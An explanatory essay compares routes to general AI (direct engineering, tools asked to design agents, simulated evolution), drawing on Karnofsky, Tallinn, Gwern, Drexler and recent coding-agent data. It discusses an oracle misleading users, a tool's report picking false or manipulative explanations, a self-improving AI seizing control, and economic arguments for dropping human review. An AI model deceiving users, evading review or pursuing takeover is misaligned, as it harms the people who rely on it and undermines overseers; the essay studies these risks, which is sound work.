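# Indirect routes to general AI: tool-designed agents, simulated evolution, and what they mean for forecasts

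## Three ways general AI might come about

General AI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most work towards it is direct engineering, in which people design, write, test and improve a learning system. Writers on AI have also described two less direct routes. The first is to create a tool-designed agent. People build a capable tool, a system that computes an answer or a plan and leaves any action to its user, then ask it to design an agent, a system that selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The second is simulated evolution, in which people run a process of variation and selection on a computer until general intelligence appears, as it once did in humans.

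Researchers disagree about what counts as general AI, and the choice of definition affects any forecast of its arrival. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, includes any AI that is roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. The systems of 2024 and 2025 did not meet that standard. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and these systems were strong on knowledge but had severe gaps elsewhere, notably in long-term memory storage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and favours measuring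 how fast a system adapts to new tasks. These disputes matter less for a comparison of routes, since all the routes aim at the same kind of system.

### The routes side by side

| | Direct engineering | Tool-designed agent | Simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the design work | People | A tool, at a person's request | A search by variation and selection, which people set up |
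| What must already exist | Working components and a way to combine them | A tool with enough skill in AI design | Enough computing power, and an environment that rewards intelligence |
| What people must know in advance | How the learning system should work | What to ask for, and how to check the design | How to score the variants |

Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, calls direct engineering the "manual AI approach" and divides it into two phases: discovering the building blocks of intelligence, then fitting them together. His list of candidate blocks has nearly sixty entries, and he calls it very partial. He worried more about the second phase. A block that works well with some components can fail with others, and the most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined between about six and thirteen blocks. But the list may overstate the difficulty.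 Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, points to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which picked up a good deal of common-sense knowledge from a simple learning algorithm with a very simple objective.

An early discussion of the tool route is an email exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer concerned about the risks of AI (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn suggests that developers would use early versions of a general AI as tools for developing it further, much as programmers use a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to compile its own code. He also asks whether people might use a planning tool, by accident or on purpose, to create another general AI. Karnofsky expects developers to ask such a tool for improvements and review the answers. He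 doubts that they would go further if doing so was unsafe, because a tool that good would already be useful enough.

Somebody has to tell the tool what counts as a better design, and Karnofsky also doubted that people could do this without first understanding and formalising general intelligence. He thought that a computer that could write a general AI better than a person could was probably a general AI already. If he is right, the tool route saves much less effort than it seems to. It is a shortcut only if skill at designing AI can arrive before the rest of general intelligence, or if checking a design is much easier than producing one.

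The main attraction of simulated evolution is that natural evolution has already produced human minds. For this reason, Clune describes learning as much as possible automatically as "the only approach that we are certain can work". Natural evolution used what he calls unfathomable amounts of computation, so the practical question is how much of the process a simulation can leave out. His own proposal, an "AI-generating algorithm", is broader than simulated evolution and allows other kinds of automated search. It combines a search for network structures, a search for learning algorithms, and the automatic creation of environments in which to learn. He considered the environments the hardest and least studied part. Karnofsky had gone further in 2011, supposing that learning general intelligence by trial and error would take a perfect simulation of the entire real world. Clune still thought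 the automated approach more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though with high uncertainty.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones. The computer tests each candidate, selects the better ones as parents, varies them to make offspring, and repeats this with the offspring. The test used to choose which candidates survive is called the fitness function.

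In *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, David Fogel (1994) illustrates selection with four strings of five binary digits. Each string's fitness is the square of the number it represents in binary, so the best possible string is 11111, which represents 31 and scores 961.

| String | Number | Fitness | Share of total fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% |
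| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% |

Selection here works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice in proportion to its fitness. Suppose that four spins pick 11000 twice and 10011 and 01101 once each, which is close to what the odds suggest, so 01000 drops out. The computer then pairs the selected strings, cuts both strings in each pair at the same point and swaps their ends, which is called crossover. Cutting 11000 and 10011 after the second digit gives 11011 and 10000. Cutting 11000 and 01101 after the fourth digit gives 11001 and 01100. The four offspring score 729, 256, 625 and 144, so one round raises the average from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best score from 576 to 729. Mutation adds variety by flipping each digit with a small probability, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. Flipping the middle digit of 11011, for example, would produce the best string, 11111.

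Fogel also ran a larger case, with 100 parents of 100 digits each and fitness equal to the number of 1s. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> such strings, far too many to try one by one, yet the population quickly converged on strings of all 1s. This problem is easy because each additional 1 raises the score. On harder problems, the members of a population can grow so alike that crossover only reproduces the parents. Progress then depends on mutation alone, which can be very slow. The same concern applies to any attempt to evolve general intelligence, because the intermediate stages have to score better than what came before them.

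In both examples, the computer uses only the scores, without any explanation of why one string is better than another. This is why simulated evolution requires so little theory in advance, and why its results depend so much on the fitness function and the environment.

### Outer and inner algorithms

Byrnes calls this kind of search the outer algorithm and the program it finds the inner algorithm. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the workings of the brain were the inner one. In a system that learns to play the video game Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the learning procedure and the inner algorithm is the trained player, which turns pixels into moves.

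Today's AI models have the same two layers, with gradient descent as the outer algorithm. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In gradient descent, a computer runs the network on example data, calculates how a small change to each number would alter the error, and shifts all the numbers slightly in the directions that reduce it. The computer repeats this many times.

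An evolutionary algorithm has no gradient to follow and can only compare finished variants. This makes it slower than gradient descent where both are possible, but it can also work with scores that do not change smoothly.

If ordinary training already has an outer and an inner algorithm, having both is not enough to distinguish simulated evolution from direct engineering. Byrnes distinguishes them by whether people or the automated search does the "real design work". Engineers often let a search choose the number of layers in a network or the size of each learning step. He counts this as engineering, since people designed the algorithm and the search only adjusts a few settings. He compares the process to evolution only when the search determines what the inner algorithm fundamentally is, and people may look at the result without knowing how it learns. He also requires the inner algorithm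 to be intelligent by itself, just as a person can think about a hard question without waiting for natural selection to improve the next generation.

Large language models are a borderline case. People wrote their training procedure, but gradient descent determined the contents of the trained network, and Byrnes concedes that the trained GPT-3 does a sort of learning of its own. He still classes the overall approach as engineering, because people invented, understood and programmed the learning algorithm. Direct engineering in this sense can include systems that their makers do not fully understand.

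### Where the ideas came from

The comparison between building AI and evolving it is as old as the field. Turing (1950) considered what it would take to program a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty people, each working at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He preferred to write a simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then educate it. The first attempt was unlikely to produce a good child machine, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

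He expected his method to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it. Choosing changes this way brings the proposal much closer to direct engineering, because the experimenter's understanding replaces most of the blind search.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a 1959 paper, but the well-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again,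 in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably from artificial neural circuitry, and machines to design all the later ones. In his account, machines take over design only once general AI exists. In the tool route, machine design starts earlier, when people still lack general AI and use a more limited system to obtain it.

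*Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1966) was the first book-length treatment of the evolutionary route under that name. Fogel, Owens and Walsh had set out the method a year earlier in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965), where they evolved finite-state machines. These are simple devices with a fixed set of internal states, and each state has a rule that gives an output and a next state for every possible input. Lawrence Fogel held that intelligent behaviour requires predicting one's environment and turning the predictions into a suitable response, given some goal, so the machines' task was to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

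The procedure began with an arbitrary machine and made a randomly mutated copy of it. According to David Fogel, a mutation could change an output, change a transition between states, add a state, delete one, or alter the starting state. The computer ran parent and offspring on the symbols seen so far, scored their predictions, and kept the better machine as the next parent. When a real decision was due, the surviving machine made it. Predicting short strings of symbols is very far from general AI, but the work was already divided as it is in simulated evolution. People supplied the data, the permitted mutations and the scoring rule, and the search produced the design.

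### The position in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, and they often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Direct engineering produced these systems, but it has begun to overlap with the tool route because the systems now contribute to research. Forecasters generally still place general AI in the future, some of them only a year or two away. The indirect routes matter for such forecasts because an obstacle to one route need not hold up the others, so a forecast that considers only direct engineering may put the date too late. The routes also have different warning signs. Progress in direct engineering shows up in new learning methods and rising test scores. Progress on the tool route shows up in how well AI systems design other AI systems, and progress toward simulated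 evolution shows up in the computing power available for a search and the variety of problems that the simulated environments pose.

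## What separates a tool from an agent

A route planner and a self-driving car can use the same calculation to find the best way to an airport. The planner shows the route on a screen, and the car drives it. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, based his definitions of tool and agent on this difference. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely results of the best action and some alternatives to it. An agent instead carries out the best action.

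Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, whose users can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice. IBM's question-answering system Watson could work as an agent or as a tool. It spoke its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also display its top candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software had this flexibility, because programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. He therefore expected general AI to be usable as a tool too.

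### The "Google Maps AGI"

In the 2011 emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky had already sketched such a system in a few lines of pseudocode. He called it a "Google Maps AGI", AGI (artificial general intelligence) being another name for general AI. The program runs as follows:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that scores any outcome by how well it meets the request.
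2. `foreach` starts a loop through a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. `prediction_function` takes one action and a fixed body of data, and predicts what would happen.
4. `utility_function` scores the predicted outcome.
5. An `if` statement compares this score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it along with the action.
6. `report` displays the winning action when the loop ends. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions.

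Suppose the user wants to reach the airport quickly and the list has three routes, with predicted times of 50, 35 and 42 minutes. If the score is minus the number of minutes, the first route is the best so far at −50, the second replaces it at −35, and the third, at −42, doesn't beat the second. The program reports the second route, but it has no code to start a car.

Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that people and computers could not already do at the time. He pictured it making predictions the way humans do, but with better hardware and more data. Tallinn replied that this function was what worried him. He argued that a program that predicts everything at least as well as people do already amounts to a general AI, so putting it all into one function only hides the difficult questions. For example, he asked what would prevent harmful side effects while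 the system worked on a very hard problem. Karnofsky answered that a calculation does not interfere with the world, however complex it is. In 2012 he added that a tool takes its data as given, and that if more data would help, it can recommend collecting some and leave the decision to people.

### Tools and oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an "oracle" as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition restricts what the system can do but does not specify whether it has goals. According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of reading notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an oracle could be a tool without goals or an agent whose only possible actions are its answers.

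An agent confined to answering questions may have a reason to mislead if a false answer would serve its goal better than a true one. Karnofsky's tool can misunderstand a question or rank the wrong option first, but it has no goal that deceiving the user would serve. In 2011 he was content to call his Google Maps AGI a form of oracle, but by 2012 he wanted to distinguish tools from oracles, because the discussions of oracles he had seen assumed a confined agent.

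Bostrom also defines a tool differently from Karnofsky, as a "system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted in *Superintelligence 16*, 2014, from the same reading group). A system can meet one definition and not the other. *Superintelligence 15* imagines an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular books about them, without aiming at any particular result. It would be a tool by Bostrom's definition. If it also published the books without asking anyone, it would be hard to call it a tool by Karnofsky's, since no user would decide whether to act on its output.

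### What the pseudocode leaves out

Karnofsky's essay criticized the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a researcher at the institute, listed four parts that the Google Maps AGI would need: a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a way to explain the result. He called these parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet specified how they would work.

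The pseudocode has no real planner because its loop tries every possible action. That works for three routes, but a plan with twenty steps and ten options at each step has 10<sup>20</sup> versions. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. Yudkowsky points out that a route planner does not check every route. He would start with a method such as A* search, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. It judges each partial route by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. If the estimate is never too high, the method finds the shortest route. A faster version gives the estimate extra weight, but guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the shortest.

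A planner for general problems would have to use much rougher approximations, so its answers would depend on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube, where it is easy to count the moves in a proposed solution but very hard to find the shortest one. Researchers needed decades, and a good deal of original mathematics and programming, to show how to solve any position in at most 20 moves. He concludes that a tool that could outperform people on such problems would need to do computer science research and write its own code. If so, a general planning tool would already have some of the skills needed to design AI.

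The `report` function raises a different problem. If a user asks why a chess program recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The tool therefore has to select what to tell the user, using some standard for which explanation is best. If the standard is a good outcome, a false explanation that leads the user to act well may score highest. If the standard is the user's happiness, the highest score may go to a message that persuades the user to take drugs. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) concludes that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". People cannot train this ability just by comparing summaries, because they would first have to understand the plans being summarised.

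The distinction between reporting and acting still holds despite these objections. A tool can report in a fixed format, as a route planner does when it lists the turns, instead of choosing its words for their effect on the reader. But the reader may not understand a complicated plan in a fixed format. A design for a new AI system is especially hard to understand, because people often cannot tell how a program will behave by reading it.

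### The master loop

Tallinn's main objection was that a tool is easy to convert into an agent. He imagined connecting the predictor to a short "master" program with a measurable goal, such as minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere. The program repeatedly queries the predictor about which data to send over the internet to advance the goal, then sends that data. The predictor still only answers queries, but the combined system is an agent because it selects actions and carries them out.

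Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was "probably though not definitely" trivial. He noted that a program limited to sending data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body. He also thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect a route planner to a car's controls. Because the technical barrier is low, his case for the safety of tools depends on what their owners choose to do.

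Putting a loop around a tool can be called wrapping. In designing, which is the tool route proper, people instead ask the tool for a new AI system.

| | Wrapping | Designing |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask the tool for | The next action, again and again | A design for a new system |
| What turns the answer into an agent | A short program that executes each action | Building the new system, and training it if necessary |
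| What selects the agent's actions | The original tool | The new system |
| What the tool must be good at | Everything the agent will have to do | AI design |

Wrapping a tool lets it act and get feedback from each action, but the quality of the decisions still depends on the tool. Wrapping therefore produces general AI only if the tool's abilities are already general, or nearly so. A narrower tool that was good at AI design could in principle design a new system that exceeded it in other fields, though Karnofsky doubted that such a tool could come before general AI.

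People can also combine the two by wrapping a language model in a loop that lets it run programs, then having the resulting agent write and test the code for a new model. Armstrong adds that nobody may need to ask for a design. A tool that searches for the most effective plan to reach some other goal may rank "create an AI" near the top, because a capable AI would help with almost any goal.

### Why people might prefer agents

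In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he has revised over many years, Gwern argues that tools will give way to agents, partly for economic reasons. As machines get faster, the person who reviews and carries out their recommendations takes up a growing share of the time.

He bases this on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a step takes a fraction *f* of the total time, removing it multiplies output by 1/(1 − *f*). When human oversight causes half the delay in a trading system, removing it doubles the speed. When the human step takes a tenth of the time, removing it raises output by about 11%, slightly more than the 10% that Gwern gives. Suppose that a job takes an AI system nine hours and a person then spends one hour reviewing the result:

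| Speed of the AI system | AI time | Review time | Total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 hours | 1 hour | 1.9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.09 hours | 1 hour | 1.09 hours | 12.1 times |

The review takes the same hour in every row, but the disadvantage of keeping it grows steeply. People can also become a source of mistakes. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

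The calculation leaves out the value of catching mistakes. One prevented disaster can justify many hours of review, and Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. How often people review the system also matters. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a daily check would cause little delay, while requiring a person to approve every internal decision would slow the system greatly. The economic argument is therefore strongest where decisions are frequent and mistakes do little harm.

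Gwern's other reason is that the ability to choose actions makes a system more intelligent. A system learns better when it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. For example, a system might search for an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 by testing whether individual points lie above or below it. If it picks points at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. It needs only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves that range and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which reached professional level by learning from human games and superhuman level by playing against itself.

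But many of his examples involve no action in the outside world. A neural network that selects which part of an image to examine closely can still leave every decision about how to act to its user. AlphaGo chose its moves in simulated games, and the trained program could have just displayed the move it rated highest. These examples show that choice helps a system learn, but the finished system can still be used as a tool. The argument is stronger where learning requires new data from the world, as in laboratory science. Even there, Karnofsky would let a tool collect data through simple actions that people had approved in advance.

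### Gwern's "trivial proof"

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always limit itself to communicating, so it equals the tool where other actions are useless and does better where they are useful. Mathematically, the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets.

This is true of the best possible systems, but people have to find a good system with limited data and computing power. Suppose a learning process can test 100 strategies. If there are only 100 strategies that use reports alone, it can test them all and keep the best. If the freedom to act raises the number to a million, 100 tests will probably miss the best strategy, and may find nothing as good as the best of the original 100. Gwern partly addresses this problem by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn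 when not to act and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He also concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may learn either more or less from the same amount of data.

The proof also treats an agent that only communicates as equivalent to a tool. Such an agent may perform as well as a tool, but it still chooses its messages to pursue a goal, which makes it the kind of oracle that Karnofsky wanted to distinguish from a tool. Bostrom holds that the different types of AI can more or less emulate one another, and a tool whose user promptly carries out every recommendation achieves much the same as an agent. The remaining difference is the delay and expense of relying on the user, which is again a question of economics.

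### Hard cases

A route planner with one user is clearly a tool. With millions of users, its recommendations change the traffic it is trying to predict. Gwern notes that such services can make congestion worse when each driver takes the route that looks fastest for them. A participant in *Superintelligence 16* imagines a service that sends drivers along different routes to reduce congestion, and learns from where they actually go. The service only makes recommendations, which any driver could refuse, but if most drivers follow them, it directs the city's traffic much as an agent would.

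A text predictor raises a different difficulty. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of text, and given the start of a story about a schemer, it could write the schemes. Gwern writes that he had thought the danger of agents arising inside tools "mostly theoretical" until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. The model counts as a tool because on its own it only produces text, but its training has taught it a good deal about how agents choose actions, which a wrapper can use. Unlike Karnofsky's pseudocode, it has no separate planning step that a programmer could inspect. Even if people withhold the power to act, they cannot read the model's goals, if it has any, from its code.

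Current coding agents are language models with a wrapper of this kind. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how the company's agent, Codex, works. The model receives a request and outputs either a final reply or a "tool call", a request to use another program, for example to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply without a tool call. According to OpenAI, the main output is often the code that the agent writes or edits on the user's machine. The loop closely resembles Tallinn's master loop, except that the goal is a request in ordinary language and the model's output determines when the loop stops.

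The user's settings also matter. If a person must approve every command, the model proposes and the person decides, which is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. With automatic approval, the same model in the same loop is an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled. The longest stretches of work without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, though typical stretches were much shorter. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted more.

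These figures fit Gwern's prediction that people would hand over more of the work. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) had already judged that he was winning the argument, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. It also credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which then mostly answered questions. Karnofsky's point about separability also still holds, since developers can run a coding agent's model without the loop.

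Some people reserve the word "agent" for more capable systems. Simon Willison noted on his weblog in 2025 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected useful agents to take a decade, because by "agent" Karpathy meant something like "an employee or an intern". Codex and Claude Code execute the actions they select, so they count as agents by Karnofsky's definition even if they fall short of Karpathy's.

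## The argument that a tool could be told to design an agent

The argument for the tool route has four premises:

1. People can build a tool that is good at AI design before they build a general agent directly.
2. Designing a general agent lies within that tool's competence.
3. Somebody will ask the tool for such a design.
4. People can test the design, and the resulting agent will work.

If all four claims are true, people can get a general agent (a general AI that is also an agent) without designing it themselves. This list is reconstructed from several authors, who usually argue about one or two of the claims at a time, often in disputes about safety.

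Premises that each seem likely can still be unlikely to all be true. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 41%. Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about this kind of reasoning in 2011. Karnofsky had described a future in which a tool is safe and nobody uses it to create another kind of general AI. Tallinn gave this less than a 10% chance, simply because so many things had to go right. Karnofsky replied that people can rephrase any prediction as a long list of conditions. Multiplying is also misleading here because the premises are connected. A tool that is more skilled at AI design is more likely both to be able to design a general agent and to produce a design that works.

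### Can skill at AI design come first?

Karnofsky's doubts about the tool route amount to a circularity objection to the first premise. If people must understand general intelligence before they can tell a program which designs are better, they could write a general AI themselves and run it on fast hardware. If a program that writes general AI better than people do is already a general AI, nobody needs it to design one, so in either case the tool is not a shortcut.

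The point about understanding is somewhat weaker than it was in 2011. Developers trained GPT-3 without a theory of general intelligence, so a simple score can serve some of the purposes that Karnofsky expected a theory to serve, as long as the score takes little computation and rises with general ability.

In his other point, he assumes that anything able to design a system must have that system's abilities. But the engineers who built AlphaGo could not play Go nearly as well as it did. Similarly, a tool that cannot negotiate contracts might write a training method for a system that can. Even so, once a tool could design a general AI, general AI would be only one round of building and training away. The objection therefore does not rule out this route, but it does mean that such a tool is unlikely to exist for long before general AI does.

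Whether AI can become skilled at AI research before it becomes skilled at other work depends on what the research involves. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides it into tasks such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), searching for network structures and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires competence at everything. Drexler reasons that progress in AI will gradually let people automate every human task, so it will eventually let them automate the parts of AI research that people still do. This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't establish the order in which tasks will be automated, and it would hold even if AI research came last.

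Drexler argues separately for the order in which these abilities would arrive. In the familiar scenario where an AI improves itself until it can seize control of the world, the AI must be good at building AI before it gains the wider abilities that the improvements bring. This is convincing for that scenario, but people could also make AI broadly capable themselves, in which case skill at AI research might come at any point.

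Some features of AI research favour early automation. Researchers do most of it on computers, and many experiments are scored automatically. Other parts look harder to automate. Drexler wrote in 2019 that fundamental innovations, and the choice of what to search through, would depend on human insight for some time. His list of AI development tasks also includes interpreting requests and modelling human concerns, which require broad knowledge of people. The coding systems of 2026 only partly fit the first premise. Writing code is a large part of AI research, but researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth the computing time.

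### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler describes AI improving AI as a process spread over many systems, whereas many writers have pictured a single program that rewrites itself. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, a collection of AI systems that each perform a limited task and together can do whatever a general AI could. In one of his examples, a translation system might use a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is still only to translate text.

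The collection includes services that develop new services. A person describes what they want, and a development system asks for clarification and suggests a design. It then assembles existing components, trains them on suitable data, tests the result and revises it. Development systems are themselves built this way, so if one finds a better training algorithm, people can use it to build better development systems, which may find further improvements. Drexler compares this to today's AI research community, which makes progress through many loosely connected projects.

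In Drexler's account, general agents are "products—not components" of AI development. The services do not need such an agent to improve, but they could build one. Drexler says they could even build agents whose goals conflict with people's. He regards a general agent as a possible branch off the path towards comprehensive services, and he expects the services to make one easier to build.

This supports the second premise almost by definition, because services that can develop anything can develop an agent. But Drexler says the "comprehensive" in his term means the same as the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Once the services are comprehensive, they already amount to general AI when taken together, so Karnofsky's circularity applies again to the whole collection. For the tool route to bring general AI sooner, the development services would have to become good enough to design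 a general agent while many other services still lagged behind people. Drexler's account allows this, but he doesn't argue that it will happen.

### Can a tool tell which changes are improvements?

Karnofsky's trial-and-error objection starts from chess. People know the rules completely, so a program can play itself as often as needed, and every game ends with a clear result. He accepted that a program could in theory become superhuman this way, but noted that the strong chess programs of the time owed their success mostly to algorithms that people had written. That reservation no longer applies, because in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Chess still differs from general intelligence, because nobody can write down the rules of the whole world or play it through in a few minutes.

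He concluded that a tool might be able to invent weapons and cure diseases but still be unable to improve its own method of prediction. It could easily write new code, but it would have difficulty knowing whether that code was better across every subject. Evolution had tested the human method in the real world over millions of years, and the tool would have no such opportunity.

Testing whether a change improves a design can take a lot of work. Suppose a design passes 50% of its test questions and a change raises its true pass rate to 51%. If each version answers *n* separate questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.5/*n*). For a gap of one percentage point to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, *n* must be about 20,000. That takes little work if the questions are short. But general AI also has to cope with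 long projects, and if each test is a project that takes a month, 20,000 of them add up to more than 1,600 years of total work for each version, although running them in parallel shortens the wait.

Tallinn believed that human thought was probably far from the best possible because it evolved recently. It had to run on unsuitable materials in a brain with many other functions, and natural selection favoured the survival of genes over clear thinking. He added that the first general AI would have different abilities from people, such as following extremely long chains of inference, and so would probably find easy improvements. Karnofsky granted some of this but doubted that it outweighed evolution's long head start. In the end, he gave both outcomes a substantial probability.

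Both men were discussing a predictor modelled on the human brain. Today's leading systems use learning methods that engineers invented, mostly in the last few decades, so the long time evolution has had to refine the brain is a weak reason to think these systems are hard to improve. The resources needed for testing are still an obstacle.

A tool could do less full-scale testing by improving parts of a system separately. A new training algorithm that reaches the same accuracy in half the time is useful, and confirming this requires no test of general intelligence. Karnofsky himself expected developers to build specialised programs that would run this kind of loop on particular components. But a change that helps in a small experiment may fail in a large system, or clash with other components, as Clune feared. A tool therefore still needs some full-scale tests, though far fewer than if it tested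 every idea that way.

Tallinn's own analysis divides limited oracles into three cases:

| What the oracle can do | What Tallinn expects |
|---|---|
| It cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do | It is not really more powerful than its makers, so there is no sudden takeoff |
| It predicts these effects better than its makers can, and makes the changes | It improves itself again and again |
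| It could find improvements, but for some reason does not make them | The situation is unstable, because a short program could request the improvements and install them |

The first case is less reassuring than Tallinn suggests. If Karnofsky is right about trial and error, a tool could be far better than its makers at science and strategy without being able to predict the effects of changes to its own code. The tool route belongs to the third case, with people in place of the short program. The tool proposes a design, and people decide whether to build it.

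Tallinn thought the second case more likely than the third, because developers would find it easier to reach a very capable system by using its early versions as tools, as in his comparison with compilers. Karnofsky agreed that developers would use such tools, but he doubted that a program less intelligent than people could continue the work alone until it overtook them. The tool route does not require this, since people can run the tests and reject the proposals that fail.

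In 2012 Karnofsky added that self-improvement need not produce an agent. People could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement, or stop once it reached a set level of intelligence, and the result would be a new tool. Stopping at a set level requires a measure of general intelligence, and according to the trial-and-error objection, we don't have one. Using a fixed number of rounds avoids that problem, but each round still requires some way to choose between versions.

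He had sketched one such test the year before, when he imagined how an unscrupulous owner might run the process. The owner would modify the predictor, ask it for a plan to take over the world, and repeat until the plan was fast enough and the predictor confident enough. But a change that only made the predictor overconfident would pass this test. Although a stopping rule can ensure that the process yields a tool, it cannot prevent the owner from then asking that tool to design an agent.

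### Would anyone ask?

Tallinn thought competition would lead people to ask a tool to design an agent. If several groups had general tools, each would want the best predictions and would not want its tool to sit idle waiting for human instructions. The easiest way to improve the tool would be to ask it for better code. He also pointed out that software teams are always looking for programming talent, and a young general AI would be an obvious choice for that work.

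Karnofsky answered that such a tool would already be useful enough because of how quickly it could design new medicines or weapons. He thought a week's lead over everyone else would be enough to make the lead permanent. In 2012 he also considered programmers who release an agent to win a race for power. He thought they would be knowingly ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

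The more groups have the tool, the more likely it is that at least one will ask it to design an agent, which is all the premise requires. If twenty groups each had an independent 10% chance of asking, the chance that at least one would ask would be about 88%. Karnofsky expected the first owner to gain control before that many groups had the tool. His argument works only if the tool gives that owner a decisive advantage within days. A tool that was good at AI design but ordinary in other fields would not give its owner that advantage, and its most valuable use would be designing a better system.

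Drexler sees little practical reason to build a general agent that modifies itself. Companies and armies want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and limited services could do them with less risk. He still thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many dream of doing so. His view of the incentives so makes the third premise less urgent, but it doesn't make the premise false.

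The behaviour of AI companies also supports the premise. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the industry was on track to have untrusted AI systems design the next generation. He called this a crazy and dangerous bet and asked companies not to do it. He also said companies were so absorbed in competing that they put all their attention into small changes to the current method. A company in that position would want an AI that improves its next model.

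### Would the design work?

Saying that a general agent works can mean that it is as capable as people, or that it also does what its makers intended. Only capability matters for whether general AI arrives, and it is easier to test than whether the agent does what was intended. The first design need not succeed, since people can return a failed design to the tool with the test results.

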